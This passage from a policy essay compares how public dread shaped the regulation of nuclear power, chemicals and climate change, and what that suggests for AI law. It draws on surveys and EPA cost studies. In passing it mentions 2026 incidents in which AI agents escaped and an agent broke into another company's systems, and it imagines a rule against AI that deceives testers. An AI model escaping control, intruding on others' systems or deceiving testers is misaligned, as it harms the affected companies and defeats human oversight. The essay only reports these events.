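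### Why countries stopped building, and started again

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, while interest rates and construction costs rose. The French public heard about the same two accidents, but France kept connecting new reactors to its grid through the 1990s. Dread alone therefore does not explain why the American decline began or why the two countries differed.

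Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019), a report on the hidden-name experiment, named the huge cost of new plants as one of the industry's biggest obstacles at the time and said public fear was not the cause of its troubles. The two reactors that opened at Vogtle in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and their main contractor went bankrupt during construction. But cost and fear are not fully separate explanations. If frightened voters demand rules that slow construction, some of the overrun results from fear. An analyst would have to examine the overrun item by item to say how much.

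Most Americans also may not have felt strongly enough about nuclear power to push politicians very hard. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a review of 50 years of research on attitudes, found that nuclear energy is a low-salience issue for the American public. The opinions people give mostly reflect their partisan, ideological and cultural identities. This is compatible with nuclear power's high dread scores, because the questionnaires asked about it directly. Someone can rate reactors as terrifying when asked and then not think about them for a year. A few people living near a proposed site may think about it constantly, and they are the ones who go to the hearings.

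Since then, opinion has moved a long way in some countries. In France, support for building nuclear plants rose from 29 percent in 2020 to 48 percent in 2024, while opposition fell from 45 percent to 25 percent. IPUR's *Nuclear power* (2026), from a Singapore institute that studies how the public understands risk, presents this as a case of opinion following policy, because the shift came after the government announced a large building programme. But the invasion of Ukraine and the jump in gas prices in the same years would have made reactors more attractive under any government. In the United States, a May 2026 poll of 1,016 people by Bisconti Research (2026) also found rising support, though most respondents still took a middle position. The firm advises on how to win people over to nuclear energy, so its account of the trend needs some caution.

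Governments have moved in the same direction. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and in the same month President Trump ordered the American nuclear regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months. At Three Mile Island, electricity prices led the owner of the undamaged second reactor to close it in 2019, 40 years after the accident, because it was losing money. Prices have now led the company to plan a restart and sell the power to Microsoft for its data centres.

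### Reactors and AI

The worst outcome of AI, like that of nuclear power, would do vast harm, and nobody can calculate its probability from past cases. Debates about AI also tend to overlook that banning a technology leaves people exposed to the risks of whatever is used instead. When Germany closed its reactors, the risk from generating electricity shifted to coal, where it was harder to see. A country that bans an AI system likewise keeps the risks of whatever the system would have replaced, which could be low if that is a careful doctor or high if it is a tired driver.

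The main difference between nuclear power and AI is that many people use AI directly. Electricity is the same whether uranium or coal produced it, so Germans who voted against nuclear power gave up nothing they could notice. Many people use AI every day, at work and at home, and would notice at once if it disappeared. This everyday use should make a general ban on AI much less popular than Germany's nuclear phase-out was. It should do much less to protect AI that ordinary people never use, such as military systems or models that only researchers run.

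Reactors also change more slowly than AI models. A reactor stays much the same for 40 years or more, so a regulator can apply the lessons of one accident to reactors that are still running. AI developers release new models every few months. By the time investigators have worked out why one of them failed, its users may have moved on to a successor with different faults.

### Dose and origin

With chemicals, much of the disagreement between experts and the public concerns dose. Toxicologists work from the principle that the amount makes the poison. Suppose a pesticide gives tumours to half the rats that eat 100 milligrams of it per kilogram of body weight every day, and that residues on food give a person 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram. If risk falls in proportion to the dose, and people are as sensitive as rats, the person's risk is:

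0.5 × (0.0001 ÷ 100) = 0.0000005, or 1 in 2 million

People who ignore dose hear only that the pesticide causes cancer and is on the apples. In *Intuitive toxicology*, Neil (who also published as Nancy Kraus), Malmfors and Slovic (1992) surveyed American toxicologists and lay people and found large differences between them. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues followed this with a Canadian survey, *Intuitive Toxicology II*. They found that the Canadian public had quite negative attitudes to chemicals and was as insensitive to dose as the American public, while Canadian toxicologists saw far less risk.

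Neil and colleagues also found that toxicologists' views differed depending on whether they worked in industry, universities or government, which makes it hard to treat expert opinion as a neutral standard or to attribute the public's disagreement with it to feelings alone. The toxicologists were also sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people, and the calculation above depends on whether they can. If a small dose does no harm at all, the true risk is zero, and if people are a hundred times as sensitive as rats, it is 1 in 20,000.

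The public also worries more about synthetic chemicals than natural ones. European Commission (2008) slides list "natural v. synthetic" among the reasons why lay people and experts disagree, and name dietary supplements as something lay people consider less risky than experts do. This fits the preference for natural products that psychologists have found in experiments.

The biochemist Bruce Ames and his colleague Lois Gold spent years arguing that the preference for natural chemicals over synthetic ones has no basis in toxicology. Plants make their own pesticides to deter insects and fungi. In 1990, with Margie Profet, Ames and Gold estimated that Americans eat about 1.5 grams of these a day, roughly 10,000 times the weight of synthetic pesticide residues. Researchers had tested only 52 of the natural pesticides for cancer in animals at high doses, and 27 caused it. About half of the synthetic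 chemicals tested did too. Ames and Gold suspected that the high doses themselves were contributing to these results, because a dose large enough to damage tissue makes cells divide faster, which gives cancer more chances to start.

Their figures are good evidence that "natural" does not mean "safe", but weaker evidence that synthetic residues are harmless. Laboratories tend to test substances they already suspect, so neither of the one-half proportions necessarily holds for chemicals in general. Weight is also a poor guide to danger when one substance can be thousands of times as potent as another. Giving up vegetables to avoid natural pesticides would also mean losing the benefits of eating them, while washing an apple to remove residues involves no such loss.

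### The Delaney clause

The Delaney clause, which Congress passed in 1958, wrote the public's view of dose into American law by prohibiting any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, at any dose. The rule was workable when chemists could detect only fairly large traces. As their instruments improved, they found smaller and smaller amounts, so the rule became stricter even though its wording stayed the same. It could also keep out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while an older and more dangerous one, approved under other rules, stayed on sale.

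In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" that they cause no harm, with extra protection for children. Both parties overwhelmingly supported the change, so a strict rule rooted in public fear of cancer can be loosened without an outcry, at least when lawmakers offer something in return. The clause still covers other additives and dyes. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration used it to withdraw approval of the dye Red No. 3, which causes tumours in male rats through a hormonal process that does not occur in people.

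### Which problems get attention

The Delaney clause is only one law and may not be representative. A 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) comes closer to a systematic test. According to *Comparative Risk*, an encyclopedia article, 75 EPA professionals compared 31 environmental problems by the risks they posed. They considered indoor air pollution and global warming relatively serious and hazardous waste sites relatively minor, while polls showed that the public ranked them the opposite way. The EPA's report concluded that the agency's priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks".

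*Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern, 1987) reports that the professionals in the study rated cancer, other illness, ecological damage and harms such as poor visibility separately, and never added them up. Morgenstern directed the agency's policy analysis office, which ran the study. The professionals deliberately ignored whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or fairly shared, which are among the things psychometric studies found people care about. A gap between the professionals' and the public's rankings was therefore likely from the start, and doesn't by itself show that the public was mistaken.

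They also measured only the risk that remained under existing controls. If waste dumps would cause 500 cancers a year without regulation and 50 with it, the study counted 50. According to EJnet's summary, the report acknowledged that the agency's attention may have kept some problems small. A ranking of remaining risks can show where additional spending might do more good, but it can't show that past spending was wasted.

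The agreement between the agency's priorities and the polls also doesn't show which came first. Morgenstern says statutes largely drove the priorities, with Congress specifying in detail what the agency had to do and by when. Public alarm may have influenced the agency mainly through those statutes. The agency's warnings about waste dumps could also have caused some of the alarm. The GAO, the US government's auditor, later repeated the finding about priorities and credited it to the agency's Science Advisory Board, but the board had been reviewing the 1987 study, so this isn't independent evidence.

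### The price of a life saved

Comparing what different rules cost per life saved is another way to look for the effects of fear. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues collected estimates for 587 American measures. The median cost of saving one year of life was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. In a follow-up study of 185 measures, Tengs and Graham calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would save about 60,000 more lives a year.

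These figures became famous, but Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, shows why they don't support the conclusions people draw from them. The EPA had implemented only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up. Almost half of the 90 were bans on asbestos products, which never took effect or were overturned in court. Nine of the ten most expensive measures in the first study concerned toxins, and no agency had adopted any of the nine. Since these rules don't exist, there is no spending on them to move to a vaccination programme. Tengs replied that firms might have taken some of the steps without a rule, but Heinzerling doubts that companies would spend that much voluntarily.

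Heinzerling, a law professor who had testified about Graham's nomination to a White House post, was hardly neutral, but the point about implementation is factual and damaging. It even reverses some of the evidence, because if regulators considered measures costing billions of dollars per year of life and rejected most of them, they were not simply acting on fear. Heinzerling also objects that the studies counted only lives, so rules got no credit for preventing illness or protecting rivers. Neither study measured public fear, so the reason toxin control costs so much remains open.

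Van Houtven and Cropper (1996), in *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, avoid the main problem because they studied what the EPA decided. They covered 245 uses of pesticides on particular crops, 39 asbestos products, and 40 sources of toxic air pollution. For each group, they estimated how the chance of a ban or a stricter limit rose with the number of cancer cases avoided and fell with the cost. The ratio of the two effects gives the price that the agency in effect put on one case. For asbestos, each case avoided had a weight of 4.85 and each million dollars of cost a weight of −0.099, so the agency was as likely as not to ban a product at about:

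4.85 ÷ 0.099 ≈ $49 million per cancer case

| Decisions | Implied value of avoiding one cancer case (1989 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Asbestos products | $49 million |
| Pesticides: people who spray them | $52 million |
| Pesticides: people who eat the residues | under $100,000 |
| Toxic air pollution, before a 1987 court ruling | $15 million |
| Toxic air pollution, after the ruling, where one person's risk was high | over $200 million |

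A model using only costs and benefits accounted for at least 85 percent of the decisions. For pesticides, guessing "no ban" every time would have been right 61 percent of the time, so the model is a real improvement, but a smaller one than the 85 percent figure alone suggests. The agency banned asbestos drum brake linings, at a cost of about $100,000 per cancer case avoided, but did not ban asbestos diaphragms, which would have cost almost $11 billion per case. It also banned an asbestos part for automatic gearboxes at $500 million per case, but that ban cost only $200,000 in total.

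The prices were high compared with the value of about $5 million per life implied by extra pay for dangerous jobs, and Van Houtven and Cropper doubt that involuntary exposure could justify another $44 million. The pattern also doesn't match public fear very well. People who eat pesticide residues don't choose their exposure and have little control over it, and food chemicals were a well-known public worry, so a regulator who followed dread should have accepted the highest costs to protect them. The EPA accepted far higher costs to protect the people who spray pesticides, perhaps because their typical lifetime cancer risk was 1 in 1,000, against 1 in 100 million for consumers. It may also have distrusted its own estimates for food, which assumed that residues stayed at the legal maximum until the food was eaten.

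One result does fit the psychometric findings. Evidence that a pesticide might harm reproduction, for example by causing miscarriages, made a ban much more likely, and Gregory and Mendelsohn found that threat to future generations was the strongest predictor of dread. But this is only weak evidence that dread influenced the agency, because it had good reason to care about miscarriages whatever the public felt.

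A court ruling, rather than a sudden rise in public fear of benzene, caused the largest jump in the table. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to protect health with an "ample margin of safety" and didn't let it consider costs, but the agency considered them anyway until 1987, when judges ruled that it must first reduce risk to an acceptable level. Afterwards, the EPA seems to have ignored cost wherever the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk exceeded 1 in 10,000. Below that level, the implied value stayed at about $15 million.

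### Cleaning up waste sites

The effect of public concern is easier to see in Superfund, the programme Congress set up in 1980 to clean up abandoned hazardous waste. *Cleaning Up Superfund* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1996) calls such clean-ups Americans' top environmental concern. Annual spending rose from under $400 million in 1985 to over $1.4 billion in 1995, and the average cost per site was $25.7 million.

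The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste* describes a sample of 150 Superfund sites. At half of them, the clean-up would prevent less than a tenth of one cancer case. At the average clean-up cost, preventing one case at these sites would cost more than $257 million. People were living on only 14 of the 150 sites, but the EPA had calculated the risk to a person who might live there one day, whether or not anyone was likely to.

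Viscusi and Hamilton, in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, tested what explained clean-up decisions at 130 sites. The risk levels regulators aimed for depended largely on political variables and on biases in judging risk. Regulators treated dangers to actual and hypothetical residents alike. Politics had the most influence on the cost per cancer case prevented at the least efficient clean-ups, where the spending was hardest to justify on other grounds.

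This is the strongest evidence here that something other than expected harm shaped the rules, but public dread alone doesn't explain them. The biases were the regulators' own, such as giving too much weight to dangers that came easily to mind. Distrust of officials also made the law stricter. Congress demanded permanent clean-ups in 1986 partly because it thought the Reagan administration favoured polluters. The cost figures count only cancers, but a clean-up can also prevent other illnesses, save a town's groundwater and let people sell their houses.

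Together, the pesticide and waste-site results suggest that public concern influences which hazards get a programme and a budget more than it influences the details of each rule. Few voters follow an agency's choice between two limits for a particular substance, but the companies that would pay usually do.

### Chemicals and AI

AI is more like chemicals than reactors in that it has many different uses, most of them mild, and its harm can be hard to trace. A cancer patient, for example, can't tell whether a chemical residue caused the tumour. AI could also plausibly face a rule like the Delaney clause. A law against selling any AI system that has ever deceived a tester would become stricter every time testers got better at detecting deception, even if the systems stayed as honest as before.

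AI differs most from chemicals in that AI systems keep changing. Benomyl, a fungicide that the EPA finished reviewing in 1982, is the same molecule today, so what the reviewers learned about it still holds. A developer can update a chatbot overnight and keep its name, and the new version may have abilities that nobody tested in the old one. The EPA took about 15 years to complete 37 of its special pesticide reviews. At that pace, a regulator would spend most of its time reviewing AI models that people had stopped using.

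## Climate change: a human-made risk with less dread

For decades, people feared climate change less than nuclear reactors, even though it also has human causes, could be catastrophic, and leaves individuals little power to protect themselves. In polls that the US Environmental Protection Agency compared with its own rankings in 1987, the public treated global warming as a smaller problem than waste dumps. Almost twenty years later, Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, tried to explain why citizens and governments were still so much less worried than climate scientists.

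Weber suggests, as part of the answer, that climate change may not belong near nuclear reactors on Slovic's map. People who picture warming as a slow shift in temperature and rainfall may find it familiar and even controllable, since someone in Miami could move to Vancouver. Only a sudden, worldwide catastrophe would seem dreadful. Weber argued for this placement without collecting ratings, so the argument shows that the theory can explain weak alarm after the fact, which is easier than predicting it.

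### Explanations for weak alarm

Weber's main explanation is that people learn about danger mostly from experience, and in many places their experience of the climate had been mild. In two experiments Weber ran with Shafir and Blais, people chose between two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, nine in ten cards paid $10 and the rest paid nothing, so the average was also $9. When people saw the odds in a chart, 72 percent chose the safe deck. When they turned over cards until they felt they knew both decks, only 24 percent chose it.

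One card in ten in the risky deck is blank, so someone who draws ten cards has a 35 percent chance of never seeing a blank (0.9^10). People also give extra weight to recent outcomes. A run of ordinary summers could reassure them in the same way. But giving extra weight to recent events should also make people overreact just after a disaster, so it predicts fluctuating concern more than consistently low concern.

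Gradual change also seems to look smaller than it is. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports experiments in which 799 people saw either a continuous record, such as average temperatures, or a yes-or-no record, such as whether a lake froze each winter. The underlying trends were equivalent, but the yes-or-no record raised the perceived impact of climate change by 0.40 standard deviations, apparently because people saw a sudden shift that wasn't there. This is good experimental support for the idea that climate change causes little alarm partly because it is slow, although participants could call its impact large without giving anything up.

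Another explanation is that people picture climate change as distant. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies climate opinion, found that "global warming" mostly made Americans think of faraway places and times, and that they did not connect it with human health. Many campaigns have tried to bring the danger closer to home. However, *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023), a review by van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, examined 30 studies and found very little evidence that making climate change feel closer leads people to do more about it. According to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), the review also covered 27 opinion polls, in which most people already saw climate change as happening now and nearby. Even in 1997, almost half of Americans thought it had begun.

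Delay may still matter to people who only read about a danger. Dutt and Gonzalez found that people made more risky choices when the climate consequences would come late, but the effect disappeared when they learned about the consequences through experience. A similar experiment found no effect of delay, whether people read about the consequences or experienced them.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert attributed the lower dread of climate change to its lack of a villain. In a newspaper essay reproduced in Random House's *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), he argued that people are obsessed with one another's intentions, which is why they worry more about anthrax than influenza, although influenza kills far more people. He added that warming doesn't disgust or insult anyone. The essay offers no data, and related experiments have mixed results. Terrorism at a theme park alarmed students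 more than an accident there, but in a simulated flu epidemic people were most afraid when nobody knew the source.

Warming also has billions of contributors. Grist's *Why climate change doesn't spark moral outrage and how it could* describes the argument that people play down the problem to avoid feeling guilty about their own part in it. *Collective responsibility amplifies mitigation behaviors* (2016) found in three experiments that reminding people of shared blame made them more generous. In one of them, 1,215 people recruited through the Audubon Society, an American conservation group, wrote a short essay and then decided how much of a possible $100 prize to give to its climate work. Writing about collective responsibility raised donations, by about 7 percent among environmental group members, while writing about personal responsibility made no significant difference. However, people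 in another experiment would pay less to cut carbon when observers saw their choice alongside other people's.

Finally, cutting emissions costs money now and brings uncertain benefits decades later. Some reluctance to pay needs no special psychology. At an interest rate of 4 percent, preventing $1,000 of damage in 50 years is worth only:

$1,000 ÷ 1.04⁵⁰ ≈ $141 today

Weber adds that people discount delayed benefits especially steeply when they could have something immediately. Cost probably explains inaction better than it explains a lack of fear, because someone can fear warming and still oppose a petrol tax.

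### Concern and policy support now

Alarm about climate change has grown since Weber and Gilbert wrote. The share of Australians who were very concerned about it rose from 24 percent in 2018 to 42 percent in 2022, and UNSW links the rise to the bushfires of 2019 and 2020. Climate change ranked among Americans' top 25 fears in Chapman University's 2026 survey, though well below AI harming politics. Marketplace reports that the same people were more hopeful than afraid about new ways of producing clean energy.

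Support for climate action depends heavily on which measure is proposed. Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, analysed a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries.

| Policy | Support it very much | Do not support it at all |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting forests and land | 82% | 3% |
| More sustainable energy | 75% | 5% |
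| More public transport | 64% | 6% |
| Higher carbon taxes on fossil fuels | 29% | 30% |
| Higher taxes on carbon-intensive foods | 22% | 40% |

The two taxes, which have the most obvious cost, are the least popular. This fits the cost explanation, but the policies also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't an experimental test.

### Believing that people are the cause

If human origin makes a harm seem worse, people who think humans cause warming should take its effects more seriously. Hoogendoorn, Sütterlin and Siegrist found this pattern in *The climate change beliefs fallacy* (2020). People who attributed climate change to human activity thought the 2017 hurricanes had worse consequences and caused more suffering than people who attributed it to nature did. The researchers call this a fallacy because the victims suffer just as much either way. But these beliefs weren't randomly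 assigned, and people who accept a human cause may also follow climate news more closely, which could make the same hurricanes seem worse.

People who hold such beliefs also tend to support action. *Translating climate beliefs into action* (2020) linked beliefs about warming's human origin and harm to moral feelings about one's own behaviour, which in turn predicted support for the Paris climate agreement. Cologna and colleagues found that people who thought climate change had worsened extreme weather in their country were more likely to support climate policies. Living in a country with more exposure to such weather was not linked to support for five of the seven types of weather, and the links for the other two, wildfires and heavy rain, disappeared in further checks. People who already support climate policies may also be more likely to blame extreme weather on climate change, which could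 explain the link between the two.

Individual experience may matter more than national exposure. *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) reports that people who had lived through a climate-related hazard in the past five years were more likely than others in their country to call climate change a very serious threat. Experiencing a heatwave made about as much difference as having a university education. This is consistent with Cologna and colleagues' findings, because people can see climate change as a serious threat without supporting a tax.

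Attempts to change people's beliefs have had mixed results. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes studies in which misinformation weakened people's belief that humans cause climate change and made them worry less about it, and both effects contributed to lower support for cutting emissions. In a German experiment with 1,171 people, messages about the scientific consensus had little or no effect on policy support. But the messages also barely changed people's estimates of how much scientists agree, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a real change of belief would do.

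### Greed or bad luck

In *Attribution to anthropogenic causes helps prevent adverse events*, Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting (2025) tested whether learning the cause of a loss changes behaviour. Their 3,031 online participants played a two-player game twice, with a new partner the second time. A cautious move paid $1. A greedy move paid $3 if the partner was cautious, but if both players were greedy, both got nothing. Both also got nothing if a ball drawn from an urn was red, which happened 40 percent of the time. A loss could therefore come from the players' choices or from chance, just as a heatwave can have human or natural causes.

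The main results concern 614 people who made the greedy move in the first round and got nothing.

| What they learned about the cause | Switched to the cautious move |
|---|---|
| Both players were greedy | 45% |
| The ball was red | 24% |
| Both of these happened | 34% |
| They learned nothing | 32% |

The gap between 45 and 24 percent is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). It is surprising because the cause had no bearing on the second round, in which players faced a new partner and a new draw and already knew the odds of each. Still, some players who had met a greedy partner may have concluded that greed was more common than they had read, which would be a reason for caution.

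Diekert and colleagues calculate that learning of a human cause would cut the chance of another human-caused loss from 29.4 to 17.9 percent. That chance is the probability of a green ball times the probability that both players stay greedy:

without learning the cause: 0.60 × 0.70² ≈ 0.29

after learning of a human cause: 0.60 × 0.55² ≈ 0.18

The calculation treats both players as having just learned that greed caused their loss. If only one of them had, the improvement would be smaller.

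The "human cause" in this game always included the player's own greed, so guilt could explain the result. People don't feel that guilt when a company causes the harm. One player's restraint also made a real difference to a pair, but one person's restraint makes almost no difference to the climate. Most extreme weather has mixed causes, and players who learned that both causes had occurred behaved much like those who learned nothing.

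### Politics as a rival explanation

Political identity, rather than dread or human origin, could explain many of these patterns. In Cologna and colleagues' survey, left-leaning people were more likely to blame extreme weather on climate change and to support climate policies. Czarnek, Kossowska and Szwed (2020) found in *Right-wing ideology reduces the effects of education on climate change beliefs* that education has less influence on the climate beliefs of people on the right, at least in more developed countries. This suggests that people don't form these beliefs from the evidence alone.

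Smith and Leiserowitz's *The Rise of Global Warming Skepticism* gives the best evidence that feelings matter more than party. It used four national American surveys from 2002 to 2010 that recorded what global warming brought to mind. People's feelings, and "naysayer" responses that dismissed the problem, predicted perceived risk better than political party or cultural worldview did. But someone whose first thought is that warming isn't real has almost given a low risk rating already, and may have got that thought from their party.

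Identity explains who worries about climate change better than it explains why people worried less about climate change than about nuclear reactors. Americans' opinions on nuclear power also follow party lines, so partisanship alone can't account for the difference.

### Slow and sudden AI harms

Some AI harms build up gradually, as greenhouse gases do. Thousands of employers can each replace a few workers, or millions of people can slowly spend more time with chatbots and less with friends, without any single company or user doing most of the damage. Other harms are distinct events, like a reactor accident. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems or a driverless car hits a pedestrian, the incident has a date, a place and a named operator. Biased hiring software falls in between, because a known company may have built it but rejected applicants may never notice the bias.

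If AI followed the pattern of climate change and nuclear power, its slow harms would cause mild worry and little official action, while its sudden ones would cause a jump in fear and quick action against the operator.

The prediction about worry has fit the evidence poorly so far. In the Chapman survey, Americans' greatest fears about AI were damage to politics and the economy, which are mostly slow and diffuse harms. The share of people who expect AI to cut jobs, another slow harm, has also risen. But answers to the one repeated poll question about harm stayed almost the same after AI agents escaped in July 2026.

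The prediction about official action has been more accurate. American and European regulators questioned the companies behind the agents within months, and single crashes had already shut down self-driving programmes at Uber and Cruise. The biased hospital program affected far more people but drew a much weaker response. These are only a few famous cases, though, and they may not be typical.

AI's slow harms may cause more worry than warming once did because it is easier to see who is to blame. A worker who loses a job can blame the employer and the company that made the software, while a farmer who loses a crop to drought can't blame any one motorist. AI has also spread quickly enough for people to notice, and the lake experiments suggest that abrupt change makes more of an impression. Nobody has tested either explanation for AI.

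Fear of sudden harms could also reduce concern about slow ones. Weber describes an experiment in which Argentine farmers who received a bad seasonal forecast worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political risk hadn't changed. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines found no such trade-off for AI.

The climate surveys suggest that worry about AI will produce more support for rules when people don't see the drawbacks. Most Americans supported independent safety standards in Quinnipiac's September poll, but the question mentioned only slower development, not a higher price or a less useful chatbot. Support would probably fall if the question included those drawbacks.

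### Four hazards compared

In the table, "measured" means that researchers collected ratings or that a law or official action is on record. "Inferred" means a judgment based on other facts about the hazard. AI's dread score is an average of five scales, while nuclear power's comes from a single question, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

| | AI | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Climate change |
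|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | Middling: 4.39 out of 7 for generative AI (measured) | High: 5.3 out of 7 (measured) | Varies: low for water chlorination, high for nerve gas (measured) | Low for gradual warming, higher for sudden catastrophe (inferred) |
| Familiarity | Low: the least familiar of seven digital hazards (measured) | Middling: tenth of 30 on the unknown factor (measured) | Low for many chemical hazards (measured) | Fairly high: most people think it is already happening (inferred) |
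| Personal control | High for a chatbot, very low for an employer's software (inferred) | Low: 2.2 out of 7 (measured) | Low for polluted air, higher for food residues (inferred) | Some control over exposure, almost none over warming (inferred) |
| Visible culprit | Usually for accidents, less often for slow harms (inferred) | Yes, the plant's operator (inferred) | Yes for a leak, rarely for a tumour (inferred) | No single culprit (inferred) |
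| Everyday benefit | Disputed: Germans rated 71 possible developments slightly below neutral for usefulness (measured) | Hard to notice, since electricity is the same from any source (inferred) | Large but easy to overlook (inferred) | Large, from the fuels that cause it (inferred) |
| Regulatory response | Investigations within months of the 2026 incidents (measured) | Strict rules, and closures in Germany and Italy (measured) | Strict in places, such as the American ban on cancer-causing food additives (measured) | A worldwide agreement, but weaker action than the harm calls for (inferred) |

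## From public concern to AI law

The agencies that questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after the 2026 incidents used powers they already had, but a new law needs legislators' votes. Public concern can lead to one only if people who see AI as risky also want rules for it, and legislators then act on that. The evidence that these people want rules is fairly good, though it is stronger on how much they value safety than on what kind of regulation they want. Even when the public wants rules, legislators often don't act.

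### Choosing between safety and innovation

Polls that ask whether people support rules for AI usually let them say yes at no cost. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

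- **Purpose:** to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or to strengthen innovation in AI.
- **Rule-maker:** government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level:** national or international.

Because these features varied at random, any difference in how often people chose them shows the effect of the feature itself. Respondents chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or roughly 56 percent of the time against 44. This understates the preference, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43 percent of the pairs, where purpose couldn't affect the choice. In the other 57 percent, the gap must have been about:

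12 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 21 points

When people had to choose between the two, they picked safety about 60 percent of the time. That preference is clear but much less lopsided than the result of Quinnipiac's September poll, in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards.

The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong. For AI in the workplace, respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms. Americans preferred governments, while Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Respondents in every country preferred safety, although the result for China could be due to chance (p = 0.072).

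Before the experiment, respondents rated AI from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk). Those who answered 5 or more favoured safety over innovation much more strongly than those who answered 3 or less. The two groups differed much less on who should make the rules and at what level. A politician can therefore infer from voters' alarm about AI that they want safety, but can infer very little about whether they want a new agency, an industry code or a treaty.

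People who found AI's consequences unpredictable also favoured safety more strongly. This partly supports the unknown factor, which has otherwise been a poor predictor of public reactions. But Lundgren and Tallberg looked at unpredictability and perceived risk separately, and the people who find AI unpredictable may be the same people who find it risky.

The experiment also can't show that perceived risk causes a preference for safety, because it randomly varied only the proposals, not respondents' views of AI.

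### Why a strong link can have a small effect

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyses a June 2023 German telephone survey of 1,506 people. It uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows connect variables such as age, voting intention and fear of AI. The probabilities for each variable depend on the variables whose arrows point to it. Software searches for the arrangement of arrows that best fits the survey answers.

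About 90 percent of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. Support was 93.4 percent among people who thought the European Union's then-proposed AI rules were not strict enough, and 72.9 percent among those who thought them too strict. This gap is unsurprising, since people who find a set of rules too strict are likely to be less supportive of rules in general. It's more surprising that almost three quarters of them still wanted legal requirements.

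People who feared that AI would become uncontrollable were far more likely to find the rules too lax. The table compares those who strongly agreed they had this fear with those who strongly disagreed.

| View of the EU rules | Strongly fear uncontrollable AI | Strongly disagree | Support for legal requirements among people with this view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 47.8% | 16.5% | 93.4% |
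| Appropriate | 35.3% | 54.6% | 92.2% |
| Too strict | 8.8% | 19.6% | 72.9% |
| Don't know | 8.2% | 9.3% | 87.6% |

Multiplying each group's shares by the support in the last column, and adding up the results, gives the support to expect from each group:

strong fear: (0.478 × 0.934) + (0.353 × 0.922) + (0.088 × 0.729) + (0.082 × 0.876) ≈ 91%

no fear: (0.165 × 0.934) + (0.546 × 0.922) + (0.196 × 0.729) + (0.093 × 0.876) ≈ 88%

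A very large difference in fear goes with a difference of about three points in support for having rules at all. This calculation assumes that, as in the network, fear is connected to support only through people's views of the EU rules. Support was also so high that it had little room to rise. Fear of losing control seems to matter more for how strict people want the rules to be, which fits the older finding that people want stricter regulation of hazards they dread.

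These findings don't show what causes what, because respondents answered every question in the same interview. Some may have found the rules weak because they feared AI, while others may have feared AI because they found the rules weak. A general distrust of large companies could also produce both opinions. The arrows in the model don't establish the direction of causation, since reversing one often leaves the fit unchanged, and Cremaschi and colleagues ruled out some directions in advance. They acknowledge that a single survey limits any causal conclusion.

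To test whether perceived risk affects support for rules, an experiment would have to change how risky people think AI is and then measure that support. In the Corion experiments, which came close to this, describing an AI system as autonomous raised perceived harm but not support for bans.

### More worried and more willing to arm

Concern about AI can even accompany support for its most dangerous uses. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries. Respondents judged how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from satellite image analysis to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated AI's risks to society, including unemployment, voter manipulation, loss of control over people's lives and threats to human existence.

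People who saw more risk were slightly more supportive of military AI, although Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Each additional point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 of a point more support on a seven-point scale. Perceived benefits had a much stronger link, at 0.45, and a general willingness to use military force came second, at 0.17.

One explanation is the *security dilemma*, in which each country arms itself because it fears that others will. Someone who thinks AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, and expects rival armies to use it, may conclude that their own army needs it too. Jungherr and colleagues also suggest that a high risk rating may just mean that a person thinks AI is important. Their survey can't distinguish between these two explanations.

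A habit of agreeing with survey statements could also contribute. People were more supportive of military AI if they agreed that AI is risky, that it is beneficial, or that international rules work. The researchers had expected the opposite for two of these three beliefs. However, in all nine countries, the system that kills without human intervention was the least popular use, and people who objected to such weapons on principle were less willing to accept it.

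### What comes between opinion and law

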